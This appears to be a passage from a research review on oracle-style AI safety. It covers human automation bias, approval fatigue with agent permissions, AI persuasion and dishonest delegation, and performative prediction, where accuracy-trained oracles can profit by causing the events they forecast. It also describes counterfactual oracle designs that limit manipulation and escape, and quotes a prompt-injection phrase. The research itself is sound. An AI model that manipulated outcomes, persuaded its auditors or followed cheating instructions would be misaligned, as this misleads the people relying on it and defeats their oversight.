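Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but most people first think it costs 10p. One group worked alone. The other could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and to give the tempting answer on others. People consulted it about half the time. When they consulted it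 and it was wrong, they followed its advice 80 per cent of the time. Having the assistant raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of what it told them was wrong.

These participants caught a fifth of the bad answers they asked for, whereas even the weaker reviewers in the invented example of plan review caught two thirds of the harmful plans. The participants had little reason to try harder. In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and gave them a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. That group rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, while the group without pay or feedback rejected 20 per cent. A hospital can reward careful checking, but it often can't provide immediate feedback, because the results of a bad plan may take months to appear. The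 *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

People who check advice also have to admit when they can't tell whether it is right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask an AI declined 3 per cent. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

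Paying people for accuracy helped only partly. When they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for less advice and got more answers right. But even when Marcoccia and colleagues reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for people without it. The drop was about as large when the advice appeared on the screen unasked. This matters when a person carries out an AI's instructions, because a nurse who says she doesn't know whether a step is safe at least delays it until someone else has looked.

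Expertise helps people check AI advice, but less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

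The table gives the share of correct answers in these experiments.

| Who answered | Without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People solving puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| People answering questions about films | 28% | not tested | 10% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
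| Doctors with AI training | not tested | 90.5% | 76.1% (half of the advice was wrong) |

The last figure covers all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the doctors who received planted errors did as well as their colleagues on those three, they got only about 62 per cent of the other three right.

A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found a partial remedy. Doctors reasoned significantly better about ChatGPT-5.1's advice when they also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. Three other AI models supplied the ratings, so the doctors still relied partly on AI to decide when to doubt the advice.

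Some studies report much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and pathologists who had been right without it switched to its wrong answer in only 12 of those. The AI improved more diagnoses than it worsened. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), though they gave up a wrong judgement for correct advice in only 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 1,592 members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

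These low figures are mostly mistakes as a share of all cases, including the many where the AI was right. In the lung study, the pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of the 120 cases it got wrong, although in 81 of those they had also been wrong without it. The low total is the important figure for a hospital if the AI makes only occasional random mistakes, because it shows how few patients come to harm. But if many of a planner's successful plans hide some harm, the hospital depends on the share of bad plans that its staff catch, and the experiments are much less reassuring about that.

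Better AI could reduce this share. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, someone who accepts all its advice is right 99.9 per cent of the time and gets almost no practice at finding mistakes. The researchers in these experiments also knew the correct answers, but perhaps nobody would know them if the planner were far more capable than its users.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the requests. Most requests were probably for safe commands, so a careful user would have approved nearly all of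 them too.

To find out how well people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over the session.

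Anthropic published the results to support a product change that replaced most permission requests with the automated check by default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own work might be more careful. But many developers evidently didn't want to approve every step. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

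Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. This is a reason to have people review a whole plan instead of approving each step, although it doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans. A programmer may reject a plan because it would take too long or because they prefer another design. An oracle that gave its users one small instruction after another would put them in much the same position as the testers, who did worse the longer they went on.

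### Can an AI talk people out of their doubts?

A manager who notices something odd in a plan may ask the AI about it, and the AI may give a persuasive answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive 19 language models were. Each of the 76,977 UK participants talked with a model instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

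One of these methods works like a planner that selects documents for their effect on the reader. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

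Opinions about politicians seem harder to shift. Scientific American describes an experiment in which chatbots moved Americans' ratings of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by a couple of points out of 100, with larger effects in Canada and Poland.

AI can also be more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about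 a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it matched but did not beat debaters who had received extra coaching. A hospital could therefore make an AI less persuasive by keeping its answers short, but the hospital would also get worse explanations of the plans.

When a person carries out an AI's advice, whether the AI can get them to act matters more than whether it can change their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so studies of opinion change may be a poor guide to what people will do. However, signing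 a petition takes very little effort, and the researchers paid participants to have the conversations.

When people use a chatbot for their own purposes, it has far fewer chances to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. After four weeks, some received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks with this version shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the covert version and 21 points with the open conversation. Four in ten people with the covert version never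 saw it mention basic income.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But a manager who asks an AI for a plan and then discusses it with the AI has already raised the subject, so the effect of the open conversation is probably the better guide for a hospital. Even that effect doesn't measure how easily an AI could persuade a nurse to do something she believes will hurt a patient.

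In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. If that trend held, a model trained with a thousand times as much would gain about 5 points, which would still leave it far from able to persuade anyone of anything. But the trend comes from models released by mid-2025, and it may not hold for models that understand their readers much better. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Researchers told the models in all these trials to persuade people, so the results show that the models can persuade but not whether they are inclined to.

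### Refusing to carry out a plan

People do much better at refusing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which someone reports ten rolls of a die and earns from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six, so lying pays. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting, then gave these instructions to 975 other people and to language models. In a second task, about tax, participants declared what they had earned, knowing that 35 per cent of it would go to the Red Cross.

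Human executors carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. People and models both nearly always followed honest instructions, so people were not refusing instructions in general.

The difference grows when a plan needs several people or machines to carry it out. If three people decide independently and each has a 40 per cent chance of complying, all three will comply only about 6 per cent of the time. Three machines deciding independently would all comply about 22 per cent of the time if each had a 60 per cent chance of complying, and about 86 per cent of the time if each had a 95 per cent chance. Copies of one model probably don't decide independently, so a hospital would gain even less by adding more of them.

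The models Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Developers can also reduce cheating by adding instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message greatly reduced it, but general reminders about honesty did much less, except with GPT-4.

Having a machine carry out a task can also make it easier for the person in charge to do wrong. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they could instead set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from cheating without asking for it. A manager who wants a nurse to falsify infection figures usually has to ask, and the nurse can then refuse.

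However, the human executors could see that they were being asked to lie. A planner could divide a harmful plan among several people so that no step looks wrong, leaving them nothing to refuse. The instructions in these experiments also came from people, and workers might respond differently to an AI. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, and delegating to an AI reduced their sense of responsibility more. Hüholt didn't study people carrying out decisions, but if following an AI's plan also reduces their sense of responsibility, people may refuse less often than they did in Köbis's experiments.

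### When the executor wants to do harm

Human checking doesn't help if the person reading the answers wants to cause harm. A system that can't act may still give that person knowledge they lack. Researchers test this by giving novices difficult biological tasks and comparing those who have a language model with those who have only the internet.

The results depend on whether the task is to find an answer or do the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on written and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of procedures in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of those with language models and 7 per cent of those without completed the core sequence,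 but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

At least with the models of 2025, a lack of practical skill still held people back after the AI had answered their questions. Stronger models might lower this barrier by coaching people better, for example by working out what had gone wrong from a description or a photograph, and they could do so without gaining any ability to act on their own.

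Some kinds of harm, such as fraud, don't require a laboratory. A fraudster can copy a persuasive message from a chat window and send it, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small downloadable model can become about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Preventing a model from sending messages itself would hardly slow the fraudster down. To stop them, a developer has to control what the system will answer or who can use it.

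## What happens when a prediction changes the event it predicts?

An oracle can affect the world even if it has no goals and everyone who reads its answers means well. Suppose an oracle predicts that a patient in intensive care will almost certainly die. The doctors believe it and stop treatment, and she dies. The prediction was correct, but it may also have caused her death. The hospital can't tell from its records whether it did, because they don't show what would have happened if nobody had asked the oracle.

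A prediction can also make itself false. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads, and a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose rules that prevent them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the question of whether anyone can correctly predict social events in public back to the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers now call a prediction that influences its own outcome a "performative prediction."

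### Which answers stay true after people hear them?

Let *p* be the probability an oracle announces for an event, and *f*(*p*) the event's true probability once people have heard *p*. For an eclipse, *f*(*p*) is the same whatever the oracle announces. An answer is self-consistent if *p* = *f*(*p*), which means it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a bank's depositors panic if they hear that it will probably fail. The bank fails with probability 0.2 if the announced risk is below 0.5 or if nobody announces anything, and with probability 0.98 otherwise. An oracle that announces 0.4 is wrong, because the true risk is then 0.2. But 0.2 and 0.98 are both self-consistent, since announcing either one makes it the true risk. The oracle would be accurate either way, but announcing 0.98 would make a bank that would probably have survived almost certain to fail.

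Some questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, any forecast above one half makes the true probability 0 and any other forecast makes it 1, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the officials' response changes abruptly at one half. If the true probability *f*(*p*) varies with the forecast *p* without jumps, the graph of *f* must meet the diagonal, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, so at least one self-consistent answer exists.

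### How accuracy can reward causing the event

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier loss is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when *p* = *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for something almost certain. An ordinary forecaster can't affect *q*, so it gets the best expected score by reporting *q* honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The −log *p* penalty used to train language models is also strictly proper.

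When people react to the forecast, *q* becomes *f*(*p*), and the forecaster can reduce the loss by making the event less uncertain. If the oracle announces 0.2 for the bank, its expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it announces 0.98, the loss is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. An oracle that chooses its answer for accuracy alone therefore announces 0.98 and causes the bank to fail, even if it has no goal concerning banks. The logarithmic penalty leads to the same choice, with an expected loss of about 0.50 for the lower answer and 0.10 for the higher one.

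In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) warns that this incentive could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. In the worst case, this is an existential risk, because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

The best-scoring answer may not be true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, with *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). The table shows what this formula implies for five possible forecasts.

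| Announced risk | True risk after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The three self-consistent answers are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, but an oracle that minimises its loss announces 100 per cent. Exaggerating the risk makes a run more certain, which reduces the loss by more than the slight error adds to it.

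Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how announcements affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated 948 random environments with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast's list of probabilities and the true list was 0.10 on average.

A different scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to design a rule that makes the error arbitrarily small when there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect them. But the rule has to penalise errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. The rule also still favours one self-consistent answer over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error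 arbitrarily small.

### Choosing an answer and landing on one

An oracle can also reach a self-consistent answer without comparing the scores that possible answers would lead to. For example, developers might correct an oracle after each round by setting its next forecast to the rate at which banks failed after its last one. If its first forecast is 0.3, a fifth of the banks fail, and the forecast moves to 0.2 and stays there. If its first forecast is 0.7, nearly all the banks fail, and the forecast settles at 0.98.

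An oracle that chooses its answer picks the forecast *p* with the lowest expected loss, given that announcing *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*). It therefore optimises over the effect of its answer. An oracle that reaches its answer by repeated adjustment treats the probability that followed its last forecast as fixed and finds the best forecast for it. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several procedures of this second kind lead to self-consistent answers under suitable conditions. In their bank-run example, a forecast that starts at 50 per cent drifts down to 10, and one that starts at 70 drifts up to 90.

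An oracle that settles on an answer without choosing between the possible ones can still cause a bank to fail by predicting that it will. But its answer depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, so its mistakes have no consistent direction across many questions. An oracle that chooses its answer pushes towards the more predictable outcome every time, and gets better at this as it learns to foresee how people will react. If people change the starting forecast to a safer value, the first kind of oracle will settle on a safer answer, but the second will still choose the more predictable outcome.

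A single announcement would not show whether the oracle was landing on a forecast or choosing one, since either could lead it to announce 98 per cent. Researchers could test this with many simulated banks, making survival the more predictable outcome for some and failure for others, and starting each from several forecasts. The oracle would be landing if its final answers depended on the starting forecasts, and choosing if they always ended at the more predictable outcome.

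Hudson lists several ways developers might get a choosing oracle without wanting one. A model might learn to search through possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Developers or customers might keep whichever systems are most accurate in use, which favours systems that make their own predictions come true. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn to pursue a good score, then influence events to get one once it can. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the incentive to influence events by ensuring that the effects of a model's deployed answers never affect how developers update or select it. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that doesn't consider the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default.

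### Hiding the answer or shortening it

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs for an oracle that chooses its answers to get the most reward. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

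1. People ask about something a machine can measure later, such as whether a bank fails within a year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process decides whether anyone will see it.
3. In most cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

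The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, so its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. For the bank, this is 0.2, because an unread forecast can't start a panic. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a message that persuades people to release it, since people read the message only after the oracle has shut down with no reward.

In the bank example, the forecast of 0.2 is also correct when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a case where publishing a forecast made it wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose customers and investors reacted to the forecasts. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast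 of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company was 10.5, which would have led to a profit of 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the forecasts.

Whether this is a drawback depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want warnings that prove false because someone acted on them. Suppose an oracle predicts 40 infections in a world where nobody reads the forecast. If the staff read it and prevent 30 of them, the forecast was useful. But a founder who asks about her startup's chances wants to know what will happen after she and her investors have read the answer. Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world for her, because she knew when she asked that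 she would read the reply.

The design also restricts what people can ask and do. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden, because otherwise there is no result to check the answer against. The automatic system has to judge the result correctly and resist tampering. When an answer is hidden, people also must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this and predict what happens after people read the second one's forecast, which the design was supposed to rule out.

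*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides the answer only in the oracle's planning model, so people still get a real answer every time. The design's safety therefore depends on what happens inside that model. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise warns that the protection depends on exactly which hypothetical the oracle considers, how the model represents it, and how several oracles interact.

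The low-bandwidth oracle is simpler. Developers draw up a short list of answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle picks one. People read the answer, act on it and watch what happens. They then reward the oracle for that answer alone, before asking it anything else. For instance, it might pick which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week, and get a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it can take questions whose answers only people can judge. A hospital looking for the most promising of ten research proposals could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

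An oracle that can choose from only a few words can't write a persuasive message, but it can still make its answer come true. A bank oracle limited to "survive" or "fail" will be right 80 per cent of the time if it says "survive" and 98 per cent if it says "fail". The low-bandwidth design is therefore unsuitable for the bank question, but the counterfactual design still works. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the low-bandwidth design for questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

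Several low-bandwidth oracles may also be less safe than one. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could get half of the answer from each of two oracles. But if they can't check the first half before asking for the second, the two halves might combine into a message that neither oracle could have sent alone.

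Both designs rule out much of what people do with a chatbot. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to these oracles, warns that users can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify what they mean.

### Asking what would happen after each decision

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision people might take. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle can truthfully forecast a wave without distancing and no wave with it. Both forecasts stay correct after the officials read them, because the forecasts affect the epidemic only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues proved that this kind of separation is what guarantees a correct answer when we know only which things influence which. This separation is harder to achieve for the bank, where thousands of depositors each react to the news in their own way.

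An oracle can also influence events by forecasting the outcome of each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that could apply to a hospital choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent, and the hospital uses whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the hospital chooses A, and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it forecasts B accurately but claims that A cures only 20 per cent, the hospital chooses B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Because the hospital doesn't use A, nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

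Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such problems in general. One of their alternatives is to score the oracle by how well the decision turns out for whoever made it. In the example, this rewards the oracle for being honest about A. But people then have to state what they want in numbers, and an oracle rewarded for good outcomes is closer to an agent than one rewarded for accuracy.

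The other alternative is to estimate (*p* − *q*)² from several cases and score the oracle on that alone. This removes the reward for making events predictable, since 0.2 and 0.98 would both have an expected loss of zero in the bank example. It requires at least two comparable cases for each decision that people take, and it doesn't determine which of two correct answers the oracle should give. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that deters it in a model that includes audits.

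Hudson's solution is to have two predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, so neither gains from an easier question, which raises both scores equally. Suppose both claim that treatment A cures 20 per cent of patients, and the hospital goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 50 per cent, the hospital will choose A. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one does better by 0.09. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where neither predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the hospital picks the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth.

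In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson trained models that could learn from their influence on a decision-maker. Without a competitor, the models' predictions across the full set of actions at first became more accurate, then much less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, the predictions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

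The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information, and nobody has shown that the method works outside such small simulations. The honesty guarantee also covers only the action that people take, unless they sometimes choose at random. A follow-up, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), extends the method to simplified forecasts. One predictor proposes how to group the possible outcomes, and the other can accept it or suggest a finer grouping.

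### Answering with a set of numbers

When a question has several self-consistent answers, something has to determine which one people hear. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that in the Scientist AI design, ordinary code outside the predictor selects the answer by following written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig proposes a selection rule that leaves the oracle no choice between answers. He doesn't try to stop the answer from influencing people, since they consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do.

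Under his proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities, *C*. In his example, a founder asks about her startup's chances of success, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the startup's chance of success becomes the number announced. Announcing 0.8 would also be accurate, but that prediction is unstable. An oracle that reports only one of these numbers is making a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for choosing.

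Heitzig extends *f* to sets, so *f*(*C*) is the probability of success once people have heard the whole set *C*. Readers may also take only part of the answer seriously. The set therefore has to satisfy

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

which means that *C* contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on some part of it. The empty set counts as a part and stands for no answer at all. So *C* always includes the probability the event would have had if the oracle had refused to answer.

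To find the smallest such set, the oracle starts with that baseline probability, works out how people would react to it, adds the result, and repeats this with every part of the growing set. For the bank, the baseline is 0.2, and announcing 0.2 leads to 0.2 again, so the process stops at once and gives 0.2, the same answer as the counterfactual oracle's.

A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the equation always exists. Heitzig also proved that this set is never empty, and that it shrinks to a single ordinary probability when the announcement has no effect. It can cover the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no smaller set satisfies the equation. An oracle can approximate the answer to any desired precision in a limited number of steps, provided it reports ranges or their equivalent in several dimensions.

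If the oracle has to answer with a range, the range often has a simple meaning. Suppose the startup's chance of success is 40 per cent without a forecast, and forecasts updated after each announcement would drift down to 10 per cent. Under mild assumptions about how people react, the oracle reports "between 10 and 40 per cent". Heitzig's detailed version of the example breaks one of these assumptions, because vague answers unsettle the founder. If the oracle doesn't have to report a range in that version, the smallest set consists of the values from 10 to about 26 per cent and some scattered points above them, which would be hard to explain to her.

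The smallest set also leaves out the more hopeful self-consistent answers, 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig offers a second rule, which finds the smallest suitable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. In his example, this gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. He doesn't settle which rule is better, and the choice could matter a great deal. For the bank, the second rule gives 0.2 and 0.98. If depositors panic whenever an answer includes a number above one half, announcing this answer causes the run, and the bank fails even though the oracle had no choice of answer and its answer was correct.

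Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate *f* for answers the oracle never gives. The calculation requires a prediction of how people would react to each possible set, but people only hear one. Developers can compare the prediction for that set with what happens, but they can't check the other predictions this way, even though those also help determine the answer.

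## Can a system be trained to predict without acquiring goals?

An oracle that picks its answers for accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, even if its developers didn't intend it to. Scientist AI is a design for an oracle without this incentive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to the general agents that AI companies are building. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that training a Scientist AI is unlikely to make it dangerous.

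The 2025 proposal divides agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are a system's means of acting on the world, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only affordance is reporting probabilities.

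Under this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased is not goal-directed if it is trained with the ordinary −log *p* penalty. It does have a preference if its developers count every missed disease twice.

By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own either. But it learns to write what people would write, and people flatter, bargain, lie and try to stay alive. A user who puts a goal in the prompt gets an imitation of a person with that goal. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for how its answers affect the people who rate them. Scientist AI therefore changes both the training data and the training method.

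### Recording who said what

Before training, a program would convert every source into two kinds of record, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said something, with the source and date. If a supplier's brochure claims that a new dressing halves infections, the record states that the brochure made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false.

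People can then ask the system whether the supplier would say that the dressing works and, separately, whether it does work. To give the second question a meaning, the design requires the system to treat the truth of a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it, competing with others such as the supplier's wish to sell dressings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system starts with a 30 per cent probability that the dressing works. Suppliers claim success for 90 per cent of dressings that work and 60 per cent of those that don't, so the brochure raises the probability only to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39 per cent. An independent trial team reports success for 80 per cent of dressings that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, so a favourable report from that team would raise the probability from 30 to 87 per cent.

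The system might still learn only what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn more, because training favours short explanations and one fact can explain many records. If the dressing doesn't work, for example, that explains the disappointing trials, the nurses' complaints and the returned stock. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption to test, for instance by asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers are consistent. The assumption seems weakest for claims that many people repeat and nobody has measured, because a shared mistake would explain those records just as well as the truth would.

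Contextualisation could also protect the system from people who hide commands in documents. A line such as "ignore your previous instructions" would be labelled as something somebody wrote. An attacker who could fool the program that sorts the records might still succeed.

The paper lists requirements for this step but does not yet give an algorithm for meeting them. The program would have to sort an enormous amount of text, and if it stored a false claim as a fact, the system would rely on it with no sign that it was doubtful. Bengio and colleagues want the program to treat a source as a communication act unless there is a clear reason not to. They also want developers to train the system from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

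### Training towards a fixed target

The system learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from combining prior beliefs with evidence. The prior, *P*₀, covers all the theories that people could write down in words, mathematics or code, and gives more weight to shorter ones. If *D* is the set of records, the correct probability of a statement *y* in a context *x* is

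*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The predictor, *Q*, is a neural network that takes *x* and *y* and returns a probability. Developers train it to minimise a loss, *J*, that is zero only when *Q* matches *P* on every question. No computer could compute *P* exactly, so *Q* will always be an approximation, but it should improve with more computing power even if the records stay the same.

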